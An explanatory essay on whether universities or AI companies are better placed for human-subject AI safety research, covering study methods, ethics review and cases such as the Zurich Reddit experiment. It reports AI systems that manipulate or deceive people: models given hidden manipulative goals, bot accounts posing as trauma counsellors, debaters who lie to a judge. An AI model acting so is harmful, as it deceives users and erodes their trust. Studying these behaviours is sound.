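# Human-subject and sociotechnical AI safety research: are universities better placed than AI companies?

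## What are human-subject studies of AI safety, and why might universities be better at them?

Human-subject studies of AI safety collect evidence from people to learn whether an AI system is safe to use. A typical question is whether someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot will notice. Developers can measure how often the model is wrong by running it on questions with known answers. But the error rate doesn't show how many users would catch the errors, how many would act on them, or whether a nurse would do better than a schoolchild. To learn that, researchers have to show people wrong answers and watch what they do.

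Human-subject research generally gathers data by interacting with living people or from their identifiable private information. This definition comes from the Common Rule, the US federal regulation that protects participants in research that certain federal agencies conduct or fund. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) adapts it for AI, defining participants as living individuals who give researchers information, particularly in systematic work that aims at generalizable knowledge. It is not always clear who counts as a participant. For example, researchers disagree about the crowdworkers whom AI developers pay to label and rate data.

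A sociotechnical study examines an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions that use it or are affected by it. Some sociotechnical studies are also human-subject research, such as one in which a researcher spends months on a hospital ward watching doctors use a diagnostic tool. Others may need no participants, such as an analysis of published wage statistics in trades that have adopted AI. An online experiment in which people answer quiz questions with a chatbot's help is human-subject research, but it barely examines institutions.

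Most of the safety questions that depend on people concern oversight, persuasion, reliance or deployment harms. Human oversight means people checking, correcting or approving what an AI system does, including work they could not easily do themselves. Persuasion is an AI system's ability to change what people believe or do. Reliance becomes overreliance when people accept wrong output, or when depending on the system damages their own skills or interests. Deployment harms are problems that arise once schools, employers or the general public use the system daily.

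### How researchers study people

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warning label helps people catch a chatbot's mistakes. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), they randomly choose which participants see the label. With enough participants, the two groups should differ in little else, so the researchers can attribute a difference in mistakes caught to the label. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several new ways that AI can make an RCT fail. For example, participants in the group without AI may secretly use a chatbot, or a company may update the model halfway through the trial.

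A field trial is an experiment run where people ordinarily work, learn or live. Researchers might give the label to half the teams in an insurance office for three months. The setting is realistic, but researchers lose some control because colleagues talk to each other and managers change the workload.

Surveys ask many people the same questions, so they are good for measuring how common a habit or opinion is. They are poor at finding out what people have failed to notice, because a user who missed an error cannot report missing it. Interviews cover fewer people in more depth. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee complained that the field's obsession with scale leads it to dismiss studies of ten people, although careful questions to ten people can teach a lot. Ethnographers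 observe a setting from the inside over a long period. They might find that staff stopped checking the AI's work because the shift leaves no time for it, which a survey would miss if its designers hadn't thought to ask.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, so that researchers can't later pick the analysis that gives the result they like best. The choice of analysis matters a good deal. The RCT guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent analysts reanalysed the data from published studies. They reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original numerical estimate.

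External validity is how far a result holds for other people, places, systems and times. It is hard to establish in AI research because the systems change quickly and users differ widely in experience. The guidelines therefore recommend that, without further evidence, researchers claim only that access to a specific AI system changed an outcome by a given amount for the population and task they studied, compared with a specific alternative and over a specific period.

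### Where the argument came from

The case for using these methods in AI safety goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI. The essay is about alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. One approach is to ask people many questions about which actions are better and train a model on their answers. The result can only be as good as the answers, and people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited reasoning ability.

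Irving and Askell focused on a proposal called debate. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a human judge reads the transcript and names a winner. Debate is a zero-sum game, so developers can train systems for it much as they train them to play Go. Supporters hope that telling the truth is the winning strategy, because an honest opponent can expose a lie.

Whether debate helps then depends on the judge. A capable judge can follow an argument they could never have produced, so debate lets them judge questions they couldn't have settled alone. But if a judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed, they will reward the debater who confirms it, and debate will make the prejudice worse. Irving and Askell guessed that a threshold of judging ability separates these outcomes, and said it was unclear whether people are above it.

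The AI systems of 2019 could not sustain a real argument in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters too. They had already tried this in informal games. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on the image and the one pixel each revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won.

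An expert debate on a question in theoretical computer science went worse. Even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, about quantum computers, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. Two debates on different topics cannot establish that the judge's questions made the difference, and the authors offered them only as illustrations. However, they show why the essay asked for people trained in experimental design.

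Language models now argue fluently, so researchers no longer need people to stand in for them, but the uncertainty about the judges remains. On external validity, Irving and Askell also pointed out that an organisation building a debate system can train its judges and drop the bad ones, so it does not have to care how the average person performs. Being able to choose and train people helps with oversight, but much less with persuasion or everyday reliance, where the people at risk are whoever uses the product.

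Four years later Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, widened the argument from alignment to harms of all kinds. They proposed to evaluate AI systems at three levels, and explained them with the example of misinformation:

- Capability: how likely is the system to produce false statements? Researchers can test the model by itself.
- Human interaction: do people believe the false statements? That depends on who they are, what they are using the system for, and whether the application marks AI-made content clearly.
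- Systemic impact: what happens to public knowledge and trust in the media when very many people use the system? Here the answer depends partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people trust.

Researchers can work on all the levels at once, rather than in sequence. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most were at the capability level, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. The scheme was still in use in 2025, when *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* restated it in a discussion of disagreement among human annotators.

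Both proposals came from inside companies. Weidinger and her co-authors all worked at Google DeepMind, and Irving and Askell wrote, when announcing their essay on OpenAI's website, that OpenAI was starting the research itself and hiring full-time social scientists for it. Neither text argued that universities should take the lead. Weidinger and her colleagues thought that developers of AI applications were best placed to evaluate human interaction, and assigned the evaluation of systemic impact mainly to governments and other outside parties. The claim that universities are better at running human studies therefore needs its own support, separate from the argument that such studies are needed.

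### The case for universities

Four kinds of organisation run these studies: universities, frontier labs, government AI institutes and nonprofits. Universities have done research on people the longest. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Government AI institutes are state bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test advanced AI. One nonprofit, Ought, was already using teams of people to break hard questions into easier ones when Irving and Askell wrote their paper.

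These categories overlap because researchers from different institutions often write papers together. To compare companies with universities, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, therefore divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

People who claim that universities do this work best usually cite several advantages at once. A policy manager at a nonprofit, interviewed by Bo and colleagues, funds student fellowships at universities because they offer ethical oversight and neutrality. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes universities as ethical counterweights to corporate laboratories that bring together experts from many disciplines. Much of the argument comes from academics, who have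 a stake in it, and about 71% of the people Bo and colleagues surveyed worked in academia. The argument has five parts, each of which could be true while the others are false.

One argument for universities is that they have standing ethics committees to protect participants, though whether review makes participants safer is an empirical question. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve covered research before it starts. People in industry and nonprofits told Bo and colleagues that the lack of a formal review system made human studies harder to do, especially risky ones, although researchers often describe review as a delay.

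Universities also employ psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists and economists who know how to run studies of people, but AI researchers may not work with them. Technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines less than their colleagues did, and some students told the interviewers that their supervisors opposed or undervalued research on people. One doctoral student described including questions about people in a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

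One argument for universities is that they can reach participants whom companies miss, such as patients, pupils or communities outside rich countries. Many studies recruit through online panels, which are pools of paid participants on platforms such as Prolific. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists reliance on convenience samples and on WEIRD samples (from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies) among the main threats to external validity. But undergraduates are also a convenience sample, and the survey by Bo and colleagues, a university project, drew 91% of its respondents from North America and Europe.

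Universities' most intuitive advantage is probably independence. A company that studies its own product may dislike what it finds, and McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, acknowledged that commercial interests can also conflict with researchers' duties to participants. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) adds that corporate labs are becoming less open and that academia must carry on open science.

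It is less clear how universities use their freedom. Strauss and colleagues compared papers from five AI companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes deployment topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. They may also reflect what academics can study, since the companies hold most of the data on deployed systems.

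Some harms, such as loss of skill, may take months to appear, so studies of them may need to run for a long time. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) argues that academics can work over long periods because they are not tied to product cycles. It contrasts this with companies' A/B tests, which quickly compare two versions of a product by randomly assigning users to them. But academics may have less time than this suggests. When Bo and colleagues asked their mostly academic respondents what kept them from human research, lack of time was the largest barrier, ahead of funding.

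### What the labs have

Frontier labs hold usage data, the records of real conversations and actions on their products. These records let a company see how people use its chatbot in everyday life, whereas an outside experimenter can ask a few thousand people to try it for an afternoon. Strauss and colleagues list user logs, safety incident reports and internal test results among the things that only the company sees. Weidinger and colleagues count monitoring of real use among the basic methods for studying human interaction, so outsiders without the logs lack one of those methods.

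AI companies can also study models before release, when a bad result could still change the product. University researchers mostly have to wait for the public version unless the company gives them early access.

AI companies also have more money than universities. Klyman and colleagues report that the global AI industry invested over $340 billion in 2021, while US government agencies gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research. They put average pay at $113,000 for a US computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. Their best-known comparison, that companies have over 1,000 times more computing power than universities, matters less here, because a team studying whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes needs access to the chatbot and money to pay participants, but not the resources to train a rival model.

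Companies' last advantage is speed. A company can randomize a change across its users without first recruiting anyone, and it is always testing the current product. A university team that spends a year on approval, recruitment and analysis may publish results about a model that the company has already replaced. This is a bigger problem for a measurement of one model's error rate, which is soon out of date, than for a finding about how people judge arguments, which may still hold after several generations of models. Irving and Askell gave this as their reason for starting early.

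## How does ethics review differ between universities and AI companies?

In the United States, the main difference is legal. When a federal agency pays for a university study of people, an institutional review board must approve the study unless it is exempt. Most universities review their privately funded studies too. An AI company that pays for its own study usually doesn't legally need anyone's approval. Some companies have set up review boards anyway and others hire commercial ones, but in most cases they can choose which studies to submit.

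### How a US university reviews a chatbot experiment

Suppose a university team has a federal grant to test a warning label on a chatbot. The team recruits 300 adults from an online panel and asks them to answer quiz questions with the chatbot's help. Half of them see the label. The researchers plant some wrong answers in the chatbot's replies without telling the participants.

The university first has to decide whether the experiment is research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). The experiment qualifies because the team wants to learn how people respond to warnings in general. If the university's IT office ran the same comparison only to pick a label for the campus chatbot, the comparison probably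 wouldn't qualify. Because the definition depends on purpose, the university can treat two experiments differently even if they look identical to participants.

The experiment must also involve human subjects. Changing someone's surroundings to gather information about them for research is enough, so showing people a label counts even if the team never learns their names.

The Common Rule does not cover a study of past chat logs if the researcher cannot readily tell who wrote them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains. This is a large gap for AI research, because people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and a log with the name removed may still reveal who wrote it. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that AI is making this kind of re-identification easier. Federal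 agencies must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

People who label data for AI developers are a harder case. The rule defines human subjects as people about whom researchers obtain information, whereas a worker who marks a chatbot's answer as unsafe is giving information about the answer. *ReasoningShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unsafe content in AI models' reasoning, states that the work was not human-subject research because its experts had only labelled text. McKee sees a strong argument for counting such workers as participants, which would bring them protection and oversight. Even if labelling alone does not make someone a human subject, the rule could cover a study of how often tired labellers miss unsafe answers, because that study would be about the labellers.

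Once the university has decided that a study is human-subject research, it checks for exemptions. Three of them matter most for AI studies:

- Surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behaviour are exempt if the researchers record the answers without identities, or if disclosing the answers could not reasonably damage the participants. If the answers are both identifiable and sensitive, the study can still be exempt after a limited review of its privacy safeguards.
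- Benign behavioural interventions are exempt on the same privacy conditions, if the participants are adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, with no lasting bad effects, and the researchers must have no reason to expect people to find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the rule's own examples.
- Research on normal teaching practices in ordinary educational settings is exempt if it is unlikely to harm students' chance to learn what they are required to learn.

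The warning-label experiment looks like a benign behavioural intervention. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that these interventions are exempt because review is likely to add little protection when the risk is low and people agree beforehand. But the planted errors are a problem, because an experiment that deceives people is exempt only if they agree in advance to be misled or left uninformed. The team could meet this condition by stating in the consent form that some information in the study may be misleading, but that might also make participants more suspicious of the chatbot and spoil the measurement.

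The teaching exemption clearly covers a comparison of two textbooks, but an experiment testing whether an AI tutor weakens learning is harder to classify, because the researchers suspect that the tutor may cause the harm that the exemption excludes. If the students were children, the researchers also couldn't use the exemption for benign interventions.

If the label experiment isn't exempt, it will probably get expedited review, which is available for listed types of study that carry no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. The board's chair or an experienced member reads the proposal alone and can approve it or require changes, but only the full board can reject it. Rutgers University's IRB used this procedure for *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people and AI in cyber defence.

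Riskier studies, such as one that would plant wrong drug doses in answers to real patients, go to a meeting of the full board. The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the university. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review. A majority of members must attend, and a majority of those present must approve the study. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they can't allow one it has refused. The board can also stop an approved study if researchers break the board's conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

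Whichever route applies, the board can let researchers withhold some information from participants if the study carries minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done otherwise and won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must disclose that information afterwards. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an IRB-approved experiment with 210 people from Prolific. The researchers altered some of the AI's dialogue and told participants about the changes at the end.

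Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) checks that a study's risks are reasonable, participants are selected fairly, consent is proper and privacy is protected. It should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. This limit matters a lot in AI safety, where a method can be more dangerous than the experiment that tests it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained language models to be more persuasive, tested them on 76,977 people in the UK and made the code public. An IRB applying the Common Rule to such a study would consider the risks to those participants, but not the risk that a propagandist might later copy the training method.

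### Who has to follow the Common Rule

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, if the agency has adopted the rule. Each institution that does covered research must promise in writing to comply, unless the research is exempt. Private companies count as institutions, so an AI company that joins a federally funded university project, or wins a federal contract to study people, has to comply for that work.

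Universities have often used the written promise to extend the rule to all their research, whoever funds it. In 2025 HHS invited comments on a shorter version of the form, and one of the proposed changes concerned this voluntary extension. Whatever happens to the form, a university can still require review of all human studies as a condition of employment, so a graduate student with no grant may need approval for a ten-minute chatbot survey.

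The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for the medical products it regulates. According to Marshall University's guidance for its researchers, FDA rules define research as an experiment involving people and a "test article", meaning the product on trial. These rules depend on the product, so private funding doesn't exempt a company running a clinical trial of an AI diagnostic device. If the trial also receives federal funding, both the FDA rules and the Common Rule can apply. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule but has not finished doing so.

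States can add their own protections. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does human-subject research in the state to follow the federal rules, even without federal funding. But Maryland's law uses the federal framework, so a company could still argue that a routine product test is not research.

An A/B test usually falls outside the Common Rule because the company funds it and typically wants to learn which version of its product works better, which is arguably not generalizable knowledge. Private funding alone is enough, so even an experiment that a company plans to publish can fall outside the rule, as Facebook's experiment on the emotional tone of users' news feeds did. A company can therefore randomly give half its users a more flattering chatbot without IRB review or consent for that particular study, while a university team with a federal grant would need to go through the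 steps above to do the same to 300 people.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that treats consumers unfairly or deceptively, and some states have privacy laws that limit what companies do with personal data. But these laws don't require an independent review of the experiment before it starts. A regulator is more likely to get involved after users have complained.

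UK law doesn't require companies or universities to get ethics approval for a chatbot experiment on healthy adults, but universities and research funders require it as a matter of policy. The law does require approval for some medical research, such as drug trials. Under UK and EU data protection law, both companies and universities need a lawful basis for using personal data and must assess high-risk uses in advance. The EU's AI Act also bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities when significant harm is likely (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). This limits what a company can do to its European users, whether or not it calls the activity research.

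The American rules may soon become looser. In July 2025 HHS dismissed Molly Klote, who had run its Office for Human Research Protections for six months. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reported that Klote had just arranged funding to study provisions of the Common Rule that she thought had no evidence behind them. HHS now plans to propose new provisions on exemptions and IRB oversight, according to the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, a US association of public universities. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a hostile account of the plan, quotes the administration's argument that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". If HHS widens the exemptions, more university experiments will go ahead with little or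 no review, and the legal gap between universities and companies will narrow.

### Review boards in companies and government

Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which Akbulut and colleagues describe as an internal board chaired by independent academics. It supervised their nine experiments on whether an AI model can manipulate people, which had 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. In some conditions the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, a design that a university IRB would examine closely.

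The protections were similar to those a university would expect. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics that also informs the Common Rule. They therefore looked for smaller changes in belief and behaviour. Their debriefing was more thorough than the Common Rule requires. Participants watched a video and read an explanation of the study, then had to take a quiz to show that they had understood it.

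Microsoft Research also has its own IRB. A company without one can pay a commercial IRB, which reviews studies for outside clients. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), company researchers tested a health chatbot built on Google's Gemini model and told participants not to treat its answers as advice or act on them. Advarra, a commercial IRB, found the protocol exempt from IRB oversight. Such an exemption means that an outsider has agreed that the study doesn't need full review, so it gives less assurance than an approval but more than the researchers' own opinion.

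Commercial boards have an obvious conflict of interest, because they depend on fees from the companies whose studies they judge. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI, found in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that ethics committees in both universities and companies generally consist of people from the institution. The Common Rule requires only one member from outside the institution. An internal company board chaired by independent academics may therefore be at least as well protected from its employer's influence as a typical university board.

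More importantly, the Common Rule forbids a university to carry out a covered study that its IRB has rejected. A company that has promised to respect its board's decisions can change that policy, or describe its next experiment as product testing and never send it to the board. No federal rule prevents this if the study is privately funded. The good evidence that DeepMind's committee supervised a large manipulation experiment is therefore weak evidence about oversight of the many product tests that a company the size of Google runs on its users.

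McKee also worries about the confidentiality agreements that companies sometimes ask participants to sign before trying an advanced model. Even if the agreement allows people to report harm, its legal language may frighten them into keeping quiet, or make them think they will lose their payment. If nobody reports the harm, the ethics board won't know to stop the study.

Government AI institutes handle ethics review in a third way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Research Assurance Board, which approved the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT also approved them, because the team included researchers from both universities. AISI's board and the Oxford Internet Institute's committee both approved *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking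 to a person or an AI.

*RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, received approval from an internal committee of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that AISI belongs to. The department set up the committee to review research on people. The committee considers ethics and data protection together, including whether the researchers need a formal assessment of privacy risks. This is sensible for chatbot studies, where the conversation is often the most sensitive thing a participant gives up. However, the ministry is reviewing its own research, and joint projects with universities have the advantage that a second institution can reject a study.

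| Body | Who sits on it | Can it stop a study? | What it makes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| University IRB under the Common Rule | At least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and an outsider | Yes, and the university cannot overrule a refusal | Minutes and records for federal inspectors; papers usually state the approval |
| Commercial IRB, such as Advarra | The same minimum membership when the Common Rule applies | Yes for covered research; otherwise it depends on the agreement with the client | Researchers may report its decision in their paper |
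| Google DeepMind's committee | An internal board with independent academics in the chair | It supervises studies, but the Common Rule does not back its refusals when the company pays | Papers name the committee |
| UK government boards (AISI and its ministry) | Internal to the institute or ministry | They approve studies under government policy | Papers name the board or describe the committee |

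### What researchers disclose

Outsiders mostly learn about a study's ethics review from the published paper, and AI papers often don't mention it. McKee used a language model to check every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and AAAI from 2021 to 2023. About 9% of the papers had collected new data from people. Of these, 25.8% reported independent ethics review, 17.5% reported informed consent and 24.6% reported paying participants. McKee summarizes these figures as fewer than one in four, although the figure for ethics review is slightly higher.

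The average covers two conferences with very different rates. At NeurIPS, 53.6% of the papers with human data reported ethics review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. For consent, the figures were 43.8% and 2.6%. NeurIPS requires authors to fill in a checklist that includes questions about research on people. This may explain much of the gap, although the two conferences also attract different kinds of work.

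These numbers measure reporting, so they don't show how many studies went without review. Some researchers will have had approval and not thought to mention it, and the language model may have misclassified some papers. The percentages are also for conferences, not types of employer, so the audit doesn't show that universities do better than companies. But it does show that by 2023 much of AI research had not adopted psychology's standard practice of reporting review and consent.

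Conference rules can cover companies that the Common Rule doesn't, because company researchers also want to publish at NeurIPS. In the current NeurIPS checklist, authors report whether their paper describes the risks to participants, whether they told participants about those risks, and whether an IRB or an equivalent body approved the study. Under the conference's code of ethics, workers who collect or label data should also get at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country. But authors fill in the checklist themselves and can answer that a question doesn't apply, as the *ReasoningShield* researchers did about their labellers. The conference rules also don't apply to an A/B test that a company never writes up.

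Recent papers vary in how much they disclose about ethics review. *Bounded Reasoning* names the IRB and gives the protocol number and type of review, so a reader could check them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* refers only to "the relevant" IRB. A few examples can't show whether reporting has improved overall since McKee's audit. That would take a new count of papers at the same conferences.

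Some researchers have no access to an ethics board. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested three ways for people to control what an AI agent may do, with 113 US residents in the final analysis. The researchers had no board to consult, and they stated that nobody had reviewed the study or declared it exempt. They got informed consent, collected no names or contact details, paid participants $10 for about 11 minutes and told them they could leave at any time. A university IRB might well have found such a study exempt, in which case the participants would have had much the same experience. But the researchers would first have had to show their plan to someone else, which could have made a real difference for a riskier experiment.

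## Does university review protect people better, and what does it cost?

If ethics review works, university experiments should harm fewer people than similar company experiments. Nobody seems to have counted these harms at either universities or companies, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. The best-known case in AI research is embarrassing for universities.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

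Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to the news site The Decoder. The users didn't know that they were arguing with machines or taking part in a study.

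*Can AI Change Your View?*, an unpublished draft, describes the researchers' method. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and picked one. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content.

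Despite this check, accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) classified 1,532 of the comments with a language model, checked a sample by hand, and found that 43% claimed some identity in the first person. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the prompt for guessing users' characteristics also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

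Posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the imitations, compared with 3% of direct replies by human users. The difference between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the draft gives no good reason to think that profiling people made the AI more persuasive. The other comparisons are also unreliable. The researchers discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because the posts were no longer online, and a delta doesn't show that a change of opinion lasted.

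### What the ethics committee did

The university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies in a project on political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers could not have run the study in this form and followed the last recommendation, because the forum bans undisclosed AI.

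But the committee only makes recommendations. The university says that researchers are responsible for their own projects, and The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the committee cannot reject a study. The researchers went ahead with the study and wrote in their draft that the committee had approved it.

The committee may not have known about the most troubling part, the personalised arguments. According to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*), the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision that lets researchers apply for approval of a group of studies together before settling all the details.

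The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators complained to the university. The university formally warned the principal investigator but said that the committee had no legal authority to stop publication. It also thought that doing so would be disproportionate, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and within days the researchers decided not to publish. The public outcry had more effect on the study than the committee's advice did. The researchers later apologised, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

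### Was the secrecy justified?

The researchers had a serious scientific argument, which The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes at length. People who use AI to manipulate a forum don't ask for consent. Volunteers in a paid experiment know they are being studied, so the results may not hold for ordinary users. The researchers also said that their accounts made only 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that gets about 7,000.

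Critics replied that the study had done harm anyway. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, denied that manipulating people without their consent is low risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

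The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users who hadn't consented. In this case, the company treated the forum better than the university did. An archive can't show whether a live user changes their mind, but studies with consenting participants have come closer to testing that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people agreed to take part without knowing whether they would talk to a person or an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants that some information might be inaccurate and corrected the false claims before they left. MIT's ethics board found that study exempt. Such designs can hide almost everything from participants except that they are in a study. The Zurich researchers were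 right that this leaves a gap, but it is smaller than they suggested.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said she would have asked of the proposal whether the risks were like those of daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth waiving consent. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as for a study in a school, and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data. She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted she might not have foreseen it.

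That is a problem for any review done only before a study starts. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that some researchers treat approval as a box to tick, and propose that committees also review studies afterwards. A US board applying the Common Rule could have refused the study or the later switch to personalised arguments, but it would still have depended on the researchers to report the switch.

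### The Facebook study that Cornell did not review

Cornell's review board did not review the data collection for Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion. For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some users' news feeds to see whether their own posts would change. The experiment covered 689,003 people, and their wording changed by only about one emotional word in a thousand. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the result in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on it at Cornell.

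The Cornell researchers helped design the study and write the paper, but Facebook ran the experiment and kept the data. Cornell's board decided that Hancock, who had seen only the results, was not directly engaged in human research, so the board did not need to review the study. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. *PNAS*, the journal that published it, later issued an expression of concern about whether users had properly consented and could opt out.

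The same thing could happen in a joint project between a university and an AI company. If the company collects the data and shares only the results, a paper can have university authors even though no university board reviewed the experiment. But joint work can also bring more review than usual. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, for example, went through three boards. How much review a joint project gets depends largely on who collects the data, so academics who want their board to review the experiment need to settle that before the company starts it.

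### Harm to people outside the study

Even a strict board would have judged the Zurich study mainly by its effects on individual users. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that rules built around individual consent can miss harm to a community. US boards also have to disregard long-range effects, and they don't review the many AI projects that have no human participants.

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill some of this gap. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. At least two panelists from fields such as anthropology, medicine, philosophy and computer science then comment on each proposal the funder wants to support. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (*ESR*, 2021) designed the process and tied it to funding because most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but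 researchers often need money. The funder makes the final decision, but it doesn't release the grant until the review is complete.

Stanford HAI (2024) describes a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that the tool could also help someone design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards, and the case led Stanford's reviewers to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. Another team planned to measure stress at work, which employers could use for surveillance. After some discussion, those researchers promised only to explain the system's privacy protections in their papers, and an employer who copied the method could leave those protections out.

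In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their research design. All were willing to go through it again. By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, with more than $67 million in research funding between them. Bias was a concern in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

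These results are encouraging but limited. The people who run the review also evaluated it, without a comparison group or a measure of researchers' attitudes beforehand. A researcher may also change a proposal without making the eventual technology safer. This kind of review also isn't unique to universities, since Stanford (2023) reported that several major technology companies were using it as a model.

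### What review costs

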